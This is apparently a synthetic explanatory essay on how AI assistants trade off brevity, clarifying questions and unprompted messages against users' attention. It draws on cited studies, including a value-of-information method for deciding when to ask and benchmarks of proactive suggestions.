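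The models could be brief without leaving things out. With the same preference stored, Gemini once kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer about the generator. With a stronger note to keep answers very short and omit warnings, it wrote only "Under an eave or awning."

Cahyono tested two ways to keep models from leaving out critical points when a user's stored notes described them as anxious and fond of brevity, and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple. The first was an instruction never to omit anything that could change the user's decision, and to mention when details were missing. Most models' answers then acknowledged gaps but often didn't fill them. Gemini still missed a critical point in 58% of answers, down from 68%. The second was to have the model first list one to three points the user must know, then look at the user's preferences and write the answer.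 This restored more of the missing content in four of the five models. An assistant should therefore work out what the user needs to know before deciding how brief to be.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that brevity can make models more accurate. Limiting large models to short replies, for example 50 words on mathematics problems, raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points. But Hakim tested this on only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models did worse on them than small models did. Almost any change of method might have helped on problems chosen that way. Brevity also failed to close the gap between large and small models on reading comprehension questions, where a model has to combine several sentences. The experiment shows that long-windedness can cause mistakes, but not how often it does.

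A model can avoid part of the conflict by reasoning separately from its answer. Many current models work through a problem in text the user doesn't have to read, so they can think at length and still reply in a sentence.

Some detail is worth including because it lets the reader check the answer. If an assistant reports only that a stay will cost £1,240, the user can't check the total. If it adds the four words "31 nights at £40", a user staying 30 nights can see that it has counted one too many. A paragraph about how carefully the assistant compared the prices would make the total sound more reliable without helping the user check it.

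Even evidence can give readers false confidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of AI explanations, retrieved text or both. When they judged wrongly, their average confidence was above 60%. Detail best helps readers check an answer when they can compare it with something they already know, such as how many nights they are staying.

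### The default is getting shorter

Companies have begun to treat brevity as a selling point. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-5.2 as generally less verbose than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. YapBench, where lower scores mean less verbosity, gives this some support. GPT-5.2 scored 87 overall, compared with 101 for GPT-5 and 112 for GPT-5.1, but the margins of error overlap. On simple facts, though, GPT-5.2 added nearly six times as many extra characters as GPT-5.

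The trend in answer length hasn't been steady. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra "tends toward detailed, formatted responses". OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, and *Using GPT-6.2* describes it as "more concise and direct by default than earlier models". Neither guide gives word counts, so users can't tell from them how much reading the change saves.

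OpenAI also advises developers who switch to GPT-6.2 to reconsider any "be concise" instructions they wrote for earlier models. This is good advice, given Cahyono's results, because an instruction meant to cut padding from a wordier model may make an already concise model leave out substance.

A suggestion in the older guide is riskier. To stop GPT-6 from pausing for needless approval, OpenAI offers developers an instruction that includes the words "Do not introduce unsolicited warnings" and also covers disclaimers and safety checklists. It applies to hypothetical risks. The instruction would remove a lot of boilerplate, but it could also remove the warning about carbon monoxide, because the user with the generator didn't ask for one and a model might well consider the danger hypothetical.

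### A yes with a dangerous exception

Suppose a user asks whether they can run a generator outside under a canopy when it rains. The answer is yes, with one exception that could kill someone. A padded reply might read:

> Great question! Generators are very useful during a power cut, but it's important to use them safely, especially in wet weather. Yes, you can generally run a generator under a canopy in the rain, provided that you take some sensible precautions. Rain and electricity don't mix, so keeping the generator dry is essential. You should also think about ventilation, because generators produce carbon monoxide, which can be dangerous. Make sure that the canopy is open on all sides and that the generator is at least 20 feet from doors, windows and vents. Always follow the manufacturer's instructions, and stay safe!

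That is 100 words. This version has 32:

> Yes, if the canopy is open on all sides and the generator is at least 20 feet from doors, windows and vents. Its exhaust contains carbon monoxide, which can kill people indoors.

The shorter answer leaves out nothing the user needs. They already know that generators are useful and that they want to keep theirs dry, which is why they asked about a canopy. The exception is now in the same sentence as the "yes", so someone who stops reading early still sees it. In the padded version, it comes after about seventy words.

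The second sentence passes the test because it gives the reason for the instruction, which makes the user more likely to follow it. Cutting it would leave 22 words, but a user might then take the 20 feet as a rule about noise and settle for ten. Answering only "yes" would be correct for most people who ask but disastrous for someone whose canopy stands against the kitchen window.

### Learners, reports and spoken answers

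A learner needs explanation that someone else would find unnecessary. A parent checking homework may only want to know that the solution of 3x + 5 = 20 is x = 5, but the child has to see that you subtract 5 from both sides and then divide by 3 to be able to solve the next equation alone. If the assistant skips a step because it seems obvious, that may be the step the child doesn't understand.

More explanation is not always better. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,718 moments when students on a university AI course showed confusion while using an AI tutor. Students were less likely to show understanding in their next message, and more likely to be confused again, after longer replies. They were more likely to show understanding after replies with an example, comparison or analogy.

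Harder questions probably get longer replies and also leave more students confused, so length may not be the cause. Still, the results favour giving every step once, with one good example, over explaining each step three ways. A student who is still stuck on a step can ask about it.

After hours of work, an agent has far more context than the reader of its report, so even a short report can be hard to follow. Suppose an agent spends four hours moving 2,300 customer records to a new database, then reports, "Migration complete, see v2 notes on the 12 edge cases." The message is only ten words long, but the user has never heard of the v2 notes and has to find them. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 can carry this kind of shorthand from its work into its final answer, and recommends telling it to write for someone who hasn't followed the progress updates.

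A better report would be "I moved 2,288 of the 2,300 customer records. The other 12 have no email address, which the new database requires. Should I leave them out or enter a placeholder?" This is nearly three times as long but takes less attention, because the user can decide at once. Most details of the four hours of work can stay in a log. The report should include the result, anything that went wrong, anything the agent couldn't check, and any decision left for the user.

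A listener can't skim a spoken answer. The padded reply about the generator takes 40 seconds at 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, and the trimmed one takes about 13. A reader can scan a list of eight restaurants and stop at the Thai one, but a listener has to sit through the list and remember it. A voice assistant would do better to name two or three and offer more.

Listeners also can't reread an answer, so some repetition that would be unnecessary on a screen is useful aloud. Someone writing down a phone number, for example, may need to hear it twice. Because a listener may walk off after hearing "yes", a spoken answer should start with any condition needed for safety, as in "Only if it's at least 20 feet from the house."

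## When to ask a clarifying question

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a table for four on Friday at Luigi's, and Luigi's has two branches. The agent can ask which branch the user means, or look for the answer in old bookings. It can book the likelier branch and tell the user: "I booked the station branch, where you went in May. I can change it if you meant the other one." It can also postpone the choice and do work that doesn't depend on it, such as checking which guests are free.

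Asking the user a question always takes their attention. Searching for the answer takes computing time instead, and making an assumption takes little attention unless the assumption is wrong. Doing other work first takes no attention, but the answer may be less useful by the time it comes.

### What an answer is worth

An agent can weigh the attention a question would take from the user against the question's value of information, meaning how much it expects the answer to improve the decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a procedure for AI agents.

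The agent starts with a list of things the user might want. Call one of them θ, its probability b(θ), and the benefit of taking action a in that case U(θ, a). If the agent acts now, the best result it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ)·U(θ, a)

where the sum Σ runs over everything on the list. If the agent asks a question q first, each possible answer y changes its probabilities from b to b_y, and it can then pick the best action for that answer. Averaging over the answers, according to how likely each one is, gives

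V_after(b, q) = Σ p(y)·V(b_y)

The value of the question is the difference:

VoI(q) = V_after(b, q) − V(b)

The agent takes the value of each question, subtracts c, the attention the question requires, and asks the question with the highest result. When no result is above zero, the agent stops asking and acts.

Say that a booking at the right branch is worth 10 and a question costs 1. If the user's answer settles the matter, the agent will certainly book the right branch after asking:

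| Chance that the agent's guess is right | Value of a wrong booking | Booking now | Booking after an answer | Gain from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 7 | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| 95% | 0 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| 95% | −90 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |

In the last row, a wrong booking costs the user 90, perhaps because the restaurant keeps a large deposit. The agent is as sure as in the row above, but now it should ask. With these numbers, it should be at least 90% sure to book without asking when a wrong booking is merely worthless, and at least 99% sure when a wrong booking costs 90.

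A question is useless if every possible answer would lead to the same action. Even a sensible question can be useless in this way, because people sometimes answer wrongly, and their answers may be too unreliable to change what the assistant does. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), real users answered questions about a product they were trying to find, and 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the product's description.

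If 15% of answers about the restaurant were wrong, an agent that began 70% sure and followed the answer would be right 85% of the time, so the question would add 1.5 instead of 3. An agent that began 90% sure should keep its guess whatever the user said, because an answer naming the other branch would more likely be wrong than right. People probably make fewer mistakes about restaurants than about product details, but the calculation shows why an agent shouldn't ask about things its user is likely to get wrong.

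### Testing the calculation

Dong and colleagues tested their method on four tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and in a medical version it had to choose among 15 diagnoses. The reward was 1 for a correct animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis. The third task was to predict which of three flights a traveller would prefer, given five earlier choices. The fourth was online shopping, with details such as size and colour removed from the request.

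They compared the method with four simpler policies:

- never asking
- asking a fixed number of questions
- telling the model to ask when it needed to
- asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold

The researchers tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and compared their own method with whichever did best. It matched or beat the best simpler policy in 18 of 20 conditions. These are the combined scores for animals and diagnoses with one of the two models they used, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

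| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best simpler policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The method did worse than a simpler policy when the burden of each question was set highest, which is when a busy user would most want it to work. Its score of −0.96 means that its questions burdened the user more than they helped. When the burden was set close to zero, an OpenAI model did slightly better by asking as many questions as the rules allowed, scoring 14.40 compared with 14.14.

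Two games with the same penalty per question show how an agent that uses the value of information responds to stakes. In a guessing game, it correctly guessed "alpaca" after eight questions, while an agent that waited for 90% confidence needed 17. In the higher-stakes medical game, it asked 13 questions and got the diagnosis right, while the agent with the 90% rule stopped after nine and got it wrong.

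The calculation is only as good as its probabilities, which come from the language model itself. Dong and colleagues found them reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses. An agent that is 95% sure of the restaurant but right only 70% of the time will skip a question worth 3. An overconfident agent therefore asks too few questions, and the user cannot tell when it should have asked.

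The researchers also applied the same penalty to every question, so the tenth counted no more than the first, although real people get tired as the questions go on. Users in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached their product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions had become irrelevant.

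### Assuming, and saying so

The restaurant table compares asking with making a booking that nobody can change. But the user can often correct a wrong assumption, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in the value of acting.

Suppose the restaurant lets people switch branches for free, and having to correct the agent reduces the booking's value to the user by 2. An agent that is 70% sure can book its best guess and say so. Its expected result is 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4, because the user has to correct it 30% of the time. Asking first gives 10 − 1 = 9. The agent should therefore book without asking, even though a question would have been worth 3 if the booking were final.

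This works only if the user notices the assumption. If they overlook half of the wrong bookings, the expected result falls to 8.2, and asking is better again. An agent that relies on an assumption should state it where the user will read it, such as in the sentence that reports the booking, rather than in a log.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on ambiguous factual questions. When they let the user correct the agent's answers, the method asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, whereas it rose with every other method they compared. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, a version of the method given no examples satisfied about as many preferences as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

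A language model simulated the user in all of these tests. The method still worked when the researchers made the simulated user inattentive, but they haven't yet tested it with real people, who may not look at the agent's answer until much later.

The experiments also suggest that more reasoning doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the request.

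### Which questions can't wait

An agent that puts off a question while it works may find that the answer comes too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that takes 30 steps to build a table by calendar quarter and then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. They put an upper limit on what an answer is worth at time t:

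VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0)·[1 − C(t)]

C(t) is the share of the agent's steps so far that depended on the missing fact. If the answer was worth 3 at the start and half of the steps have relied on a guess, the answer is now worth at most 1.5.

To measure this loss, Gulati and colleagues took 84 tasks with a fact missing from the instructions. They supplied the fact in a message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the task normally took. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment measured the value of the answer and not the agents' skill at asking. These are the results on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that require an agent to use software tools:

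| Tasks completed in at least one of three attempts | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions from the start | 80% | 57% |
| Fact supplied after 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never supplied | 40% | 33% |

An agent that is unsure of its goal, meaning what it should produce, should ask within the first tenth of the work, because almost every step depends on the goal. It can wait longer to ask about its input, meaning the data it should use, because it may find the right data itself. Gulati and colleagues put the limit for asking about input at about halfway through the work, but this is generous, since an answer given 30% of the way through raised success by only three percentage points.

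They also state that getting an answer after the midpoint of a task is worse than never asking. Their results support this in only a few cases. On code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the steps succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. A late question can still be worth asking if the agent has time to use the answer. On a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, agents succeeded too rarely to show a clear pattern.

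The researchers then gave three models from around the end of 2025 100 sessions each of the simulated company tasks and let them ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, so asking more often clearly wasn't enough, though the two models differ in many other ways.

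An early question is also less likely to interrupt the user, who has just typed the request. An agent can usually ask its early questions in one message, but it should leave out any that it could answer with a quick look at the files.

### Several agents, one person

The calculations so far assume that the user is free to answer, but agents that share one user may have to wait, as they do in Wang and colleagues' model. Each agent in the model is missing one fact. In each period, it can search the records for that fact or do a unit of work that doesn't require it. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working while it waits.

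Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If p is the probability that the fact is in the records, and α is the chance that a search finds a fact that is there, the probability of success after k failures is

q(k) = p·α·(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p·(1 − α)^k]

With p at 60% and α at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. When the agent should give up and ask depends on how bad an interruption is compared with delay. In one of the paper's examples, the agent should ask at once if interrupting the person is at most 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, search once first if it is 3 times as bad, and search three times first if it is 8 times as bad.

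Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do should sometimes make an agent quicker to ask, even though it could use the time productively if it waited. Suppose the person is always available, and each period of delay, each interruption and each answer carries a penalty of 1. A search carries a penalty of 0.1 and has a 50% chance of finding the fact, and a second search would be pointless.

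If the agent has no other work, it should search before asking. Asking at once carries a penalty of 3, for one period of delay, one interruption and one answer. Searching first carries a penalty of 1.1, and half the time the agent still has to ask, so the expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.6.

Now suppose the agent also has one unit of other work. If it asks at once, it can do that work while the person answers and finish everything in one period, for a total loss of 3. If it searches first, it incurs a loss of 1.1 and still has the work to do. The work takes another period, which adds 1 if the search succeeded and 3 if the agent also has to ask. The expected total is then 3.1, so the agent should ask at once.

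The agent should ask sooner here because searching would now delay its work, while waiting for an answer wouldn't. But asking is only slightly better, and the choice depends on how heavily the person's time is weighted. If each answer counted as a burden of 2 instead of 1, the total would be 4 for asking and 3.6 for searching first, so the agent should search first again. If a company sets this weight too low, its agents will finish quickly by sending their users more questions.

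When several agents have questions waiting, which one the person should answer first depends on the whole queue. One of the paper's examples starts with two purchases. Purchase A is urgent, and its missing fact is probably in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, and its missing fact probably isn't in the records. When only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first, because the expected total cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first.

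Then a third purchase, C, arrives, and only the person can supply its missing fact. Now the person should answer B first, for 7.36 compared with 7.65. While they do, A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C. A and B haven't changed, so a score computed from each task alone couldn't have ordered them correctly both times.

An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair, then use the pairs to estimate how much the tasks delay one another. Suppose two agents each need an answer to continue, and the person is available half the time. The agent answered second waits two extra periods on average, and the method counts that delay against answering the other agent first.

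On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

Most of that saving comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking on each task. A policy that did this but ignored the other agents did only about 1% worse than the full method. Coordination matters more in larger groups, where the full method's saving over that policy grew to 12% with 48 tasks. For someone with three agents, it matters more that each agent searches before asking than how their questions are queued.

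In the model, people always answer correctly, a successful search never returns an outdated fact, and the system has good estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is free. When the researchers made the system underestimate the person's availability, the simpler policy did better. The person's availability in one period also doesn't affect the next, whereas real people often answer several questions in a row. Agents in the model never act on a guess, so we can't use it to work out when they should make an assumption instead of joining the queue.

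### How people react to being asked

Clarifying questions can please users and make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant to plan everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three answers of about 200 words, two of which each broke one stated requirement.

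| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers that people asked to change to suit their preferences | 19% | 11% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (scale to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better, and they saw less need to double-check its answers. This was partly reasonable, because the assistant had used their preferences and they had less to change. But they also accepted more faulty answers, which the questions had done nothing to correct.

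The effect was strongest when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of these faulty answers, compared with 43% when the fault concerned something else. In one task of the second kind, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to fit it themselves, then recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

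Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people relaxed because of the conversation or because the answer matched their choice, since the two happened together. Participants also didn't have to live in the apartment they picked, and people may check more carefully when they do. Still, satisfaction would be a poor measure of an assistant's questions, because in this study it rose with the number of mistakes people let through. An assistant that has asked about installation should check its recommendation against the deadline before it replies, because the user is now less likely to do so.

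*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), an older study of web search, also found that people liked clarification. Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used a search engine's clarifying options than in the engine's sessions overall. But people chose whether to use the options, and those who did may already have differed from everyone else.

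### A preference the user hasn't formed

A clarifying question is useful only if the user can answer it. Suppose a user asks for an invitation to their father's seventieth birthday "with a bit of character". If the assistant asks what tone they want and they reply that they aren't sure, the question has taken up their attention without giving the assistant a better idea of which tone they would prefer.

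Users often seem to need help before they can answer a clarifying question. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, such as its neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

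In a shopping test by the same researchers, a simulated user could recognise the right product only after learning about its features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the product 94% of the time when given the full list of preferences at the start. When it had to help the user discover them over five turns of conversation, the two chose correctly only 28% of the time.

Showing something is often better than asking. For the birthday, the assistant could offer two opening lines:

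> Please join us for lunch to celebrate Peter's seventieth birthday.

> Dad is turning 70 and has asked for no fuss, so please come and make some.

These take about ten seconds to read, and most people would know at once whether they preferred one or wanted something in between. The assistant has also begun the work, so the user is reading more than just a question.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI assistants on 75 people who were writing stories, poems and essays. One group used an ordinary model, and a second used the same model with an instruction to help them discover what they wanted. A third used a version the researchers had trained to offer options while the user was unsure and to proceed with the draft once the user had decided.

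Of the people who used the trained model, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the instructed one. With about 25 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The comments are more informative. Some people said the instructed model "wasted time" before it started writing, while some users of the trained model found its options "overwhelming". Two or three short samples are probably enough, and an assistant should offer them only for choices the user would care about.

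### An action nobody can undo

Stating an assumption and proceeding doesn't work when the user can't correct the result. If an agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday, telling the user what it assumed won't get the money back. The last row of the table applies in such cases, and the agent should ask even when it is 95% sure.

The agent's estimate of its own reliability matters most when an action is high-stakes and irreversible. With a loss of 90 at stake, it should ask unless it is more than about 99% sure. If it believes it is 99.5% sure but is really right 95% of the time, it will skip a question with an expected benefit of about 5 and a burden on the user of only 1. Models aren't reliable enough at judging such small risks, so a fixed rule is safer: the agent must settle any doubt about such an action, whatever the result of the calculation.

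An agent booking a flight should ask about an unclear travel date before it starts comparing flights. If it waits until it asks for approval to pay, it may already have compared forty flights for the wrong day.

Sometimes the agent can make the action reversible instead of asking. Suppose a refundable ticket costs the user an extra 2, and correcting a wrong date costs another 2. If the agent is 95% sure of the date, buying the refundable ticket gives 10 − 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 7.9, while asking gives 9, so the agent should ask if the user can reply in time. If the user is asleep and the fare expires at midnight, buying the refundable ticket is better, provided the user has already allowed the agent to spend the money.

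### An answer that is already in the files

If an agent needs a delivery address and last month's order has it, the agent should look there before asking the user. A search that takes a few seconds is nearly always better than interrupting the user, and users are annoyed when an agent asks for something they have already given it.

The agent does have to recognise the right record. In Wang and colleagues' test with purchasing tasks, agents had to find a delivery deadline among outdated drafts and documents about other purchases. They identified it all 91 times it was there, and in the 276 cases where it was missing, they never mistook another document for it. But the researchers wrote each set of documents so that it either settled the question or clearly didn't. People's real files are messier, and can list two addresses without noting which one is current.

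An agent should sometimes ask the user for information instead of searching for it. After several failed searches, another will probably fail too, and a short question may save the user a long delay. The agent should also ask when the information, such as an address, is probably in messages that the user hasn't shared, because it shouldn't search those itself.

A record of a user's past choices can be accurate but out of date. Someone who has always booked aisle seats may want a window this time because they are travelling with a child. If the choice is easy to change, the agent can follow the record and mention it: "I chose an aisle seat, as on your last four flights." The user can check that in about three seconds and only has to reply if it is wrong.

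## Messages the user did not ask for

Proactive messages, which an assistant sends without being asked, are easy to confuse with reminders and other notices. Suppose an assistant checks a user's email and, without being asked, writes, "Your car insurance runs out on Friday, and I can't find a renewal." That is a proactive message. If the user had asked for a reminder on Wednesday, the same words would be a scheduled reminder. If they had asked the assistant to renew the policy, "I've renewed your policy" would be a notice that the job was done. Renewing the policy without asking would be an action, and it could cost the user money even if the assistant never sent a message.

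The user has already decided that a reminder or a notice is worth hearing, but the assistant has to guess whether a proactive message is. Many products fall in between, because people can agree to part of a message in advance. For example, someone who turns on a daily briefing chooses when to hear from the assistant but not what it will tell them, while someone who asks to know when a parcel arrives chooses the subject and leaves the timing to the assistant.

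### The paperclip

The best-known program to send such messages was the Office Assistant, which Microsoft introduced with Office 97. It usually took the form of an animated paperclip, nicknamed Clippy, that offered tips while people worked. If someone typed "Dear" at the top of a page, it displayed the message "It looks like you're writing a letter. Would you like help?" Many users hated it. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and later removed it.

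Horvitz's group at Microsoft had built a research prototype that used a person's recent actions and history with the program to estimate whether they needed help. The Office Assistant (the paperclip) relied on simpler rules for its tips, so it interrupted people without a good estimate of whether they wanted help, and it adjusted little when they refused. It also kept no lasting record of what each user already knew, so someone writing their two-hundredth letter could get the same offer as someone writing their first.

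### Morning briefings and background agents

Several recent products avoid the paperclip's bad timing by messaging users once a day. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that let ChatGPT "start the conversation". Pulse did research overnight and presented it in the morning as short summaries. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, Pulse chose topics from the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and from their email and calendar if they allowed it. Someone who had asked about an urban garden might get advice the next morning on which tomatoes to plant.

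Google released a similar experiment, CC, late in 2025. Google Labs' *CC* describes a morning email drawn from the user's Gmail, calendar and files. The email could include replies that CC had drafted without being asked, but CC could send email only to the user, so it could not send a bad draft to anyone else.

Both products have since changed. OpenAI is replacing Pulse with scheduled tasks, which users set up by telling ChatGPT what they want and when. OpenAI says proactive features were most useful when they were "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user". Google's briefing became Daily Brief, a feature of its Gemini assistant. *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* (Li, 2026) describes it as a list of the user's tasks and priorities for the day.

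| | How often it runs | How it starts | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse | Once a day | User turns it on | Change a setting |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Up to once an hour, or when something happens in a connected app | User creates each task, with one exception | Pause or delete the task |
| CC in 2025 | Every morning | User signs up | Disconnect it |
| Gemini's Daily Brief | Every morning | Automatically, for eligible users | Change a setting, or turn off only the notification |

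Google used to send its briefing only to people who requested it, and now sends it unless they opt out. OpenAI has mostly gone the other way, but OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* mentions an exception. When a user connects a bank or other financial account, ChatGPT may create a "Weekly finances update" that they didn't ask for. The update appears in their list of scheduled tasks, but they receive it as a proactive message.

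A task can run often without taking much of the user's attention. An hourly check for a parcel runs 24 times a day but should produce only one message, when the parcel arrives. OpenAI also lets paying users create tasks that respond to events such as new emails, and these can run up to 720 times a day in total. If every run sent a notification, the user would get one every two minutes. The limit is meant to restrict computing, so it is up to users to describe their tasks narrowly enough to avoid unnecessary messages.

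In September 2026 Google relaunched CC as an agent for households. *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) presents it as a way to spend less time on logistics. *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that up to six people can share its calendars, reminders and briefings. Sharing also multiplies the reading. A two-minute briefing read by six people takes twelve minutes of the household's time, and an item about one child's football practice has to be worth a glance from everyone.

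Programmers have begun to leave agents running in the background, and some of these check for problems on a schedule. Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* proposes a more selective agent that would also track what the programmer is doing. It would choose whether to send a notification, ask a question, prepare a draft or stay silent. A draft suits work that is clear but not urgent, because the programmer can look at it at any time. Google Labs wants developers to score silence as a decision, which is sensible because an agent that rightly ignored a trivial fault would otherwise look the same as one that never noticed it. The essay describes what one company hopes to build and reports no results showing that such agents work.

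### Counting unwanted offers

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, built an early test of whether AI models offer help at the right time. They recorded what people did on their computers while programming, writing and handling everyday matters, and used 233 of the recorded events to test models. After each event, a model could suggest a task or stay silent. The test classified each choice as a useful offer, a false alarm, a missed need or a correct silence, much like Horvitz's four outcomes.

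Lu and colleagues used a reward model to judge which offers the user would have accepted. They trained it on human annotators' judgements, and it matched the annotators' majority verdict in 92% of 120 test cases. When they instead used GPT-4o, without this training, it accepted every offer the annotators had classed as a false alarm.

| | Needs the model caught | Offers the user would accept |
|---|---|---|
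| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 48% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained for the task | 100% | 50% |

Most of the models Lu and colleagues tested rarely missed a need, largely because they almost always offered help. The researchers had told them to offer only essential help, but at least half of every model's offers were false alarms. GPT-4o mini made suggestions even when someone was just switching between programs. These models are now two years old, so the percentages are out of date, but the scoring method is still in use.

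That method can reward an assistant for taking up more of the user's time. When Lu and colleagues let the models make up to three suggestions at once, and counted the offer as accepted if any of them was good, GPT-4o mini's acceptance rate rose from 35% to 65%. Over 100 offers, a user might then read 300 suggestions instead of 100 to find something useful 65 times instead of 35. Some users would accept the extra reading, but the benchmark counts the change as pure improvement because its score doesn't account for reading time.

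Making a model more cautious also caused it to miss needs. When GPT-4o mini got feedback from the reward model before making an offer, 64% of its offers were acceptable, but it detected only 55% of the needs.

Liu and colleagues used the same benchmark to test their small separate model, which decides when a language model should speak. The small model keeps a map of the files, programs and web pages the user has recently used. It takes about 14 milliseconds to judge each new event on a laptop, so it can run constantly. It raised the F1 scores of all 14 language models they tried, by 16.7 points on average.

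Better timing explains only a little of this gain. When the researchers let the language models speak after every event but kept everything else the same, the average score fell by 3.2 points. When they kept the timing but used random files and pages instead of the ones the small model had picked, it fell by 8.6. The AI judge standing in for users seems to have based its scores more on whether a suggestion concerned the right document than on when it came.

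The small model was also weak at recognising when to stay silent, an ability the paperclip lacked. About 14% of the test events were moments when any offer would have been unwelcome. Given one of these and one other event, the model could tell which was which 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 60% for the best of the language models that Liu and colleagues trained or adapted. So an assistant doesn't need a language model to decide when to speak, but neither kind of model was good at recognising when to leave someone alone.

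### Needs that users leave unsaid

*π-Bench* (2026) tests the related skill of working out what a user wants but hasn't mentioned. Most of its tasks start with a request, so it measures anticipation more than unprompted messages. Five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, each bring 20 tasks to an agent. The tasks contain 524 unstated needs, such as following a file-naming rule the user set in an earlier session.

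An agent gets credit for an unstated need if it meets the need unprompted or asks about it before the user has to raise it. A separate score measures how much of a checklist the finished work completes. The two scores differed widely on tasks that involved handing over a legal case, where agents completed 84% of the checklist on average but caught only 38% of the unstated needs, so users had to raise matters such as missing documents themselves. Overall, GPT-5.4 caught the most unstated needs of the nine models, at 67%, and Kimi K2.5 caught the fewest, at 43%.

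Without access to related earlier sessions, three models caught a smaller share of the user's needs, down 9.5 points on average. The quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points, but the user had to explain more of the job.

The benchmark gives an agent as much credit for asking about a need as for meeting it, and it doesn't penalize needless questions. An agent that asked about everything it could think of might score well but exhaust a real user.

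### What programmers did with unprompted suggestions

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 15 professional developers worked for five days in their everyday jobs with a proactive assistant that suggested improvements to their code. An earlier version opened its chat window by itself, but developers found this intrusive, so the final version showed a small cue that they could open, dismiss or ignore.

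The cue appeared 229 times, at three kinds of moment. Developers opened 52% of the suggestions that came after a commit, when a programmer saves finished work to the project's history. They opened 46% of those that followed a vague request to the AI. They opened 31% of those that appeared just after they had rejected an edit by the AI, and actively dismissed 62%. One developer said these felt "like advertisement".

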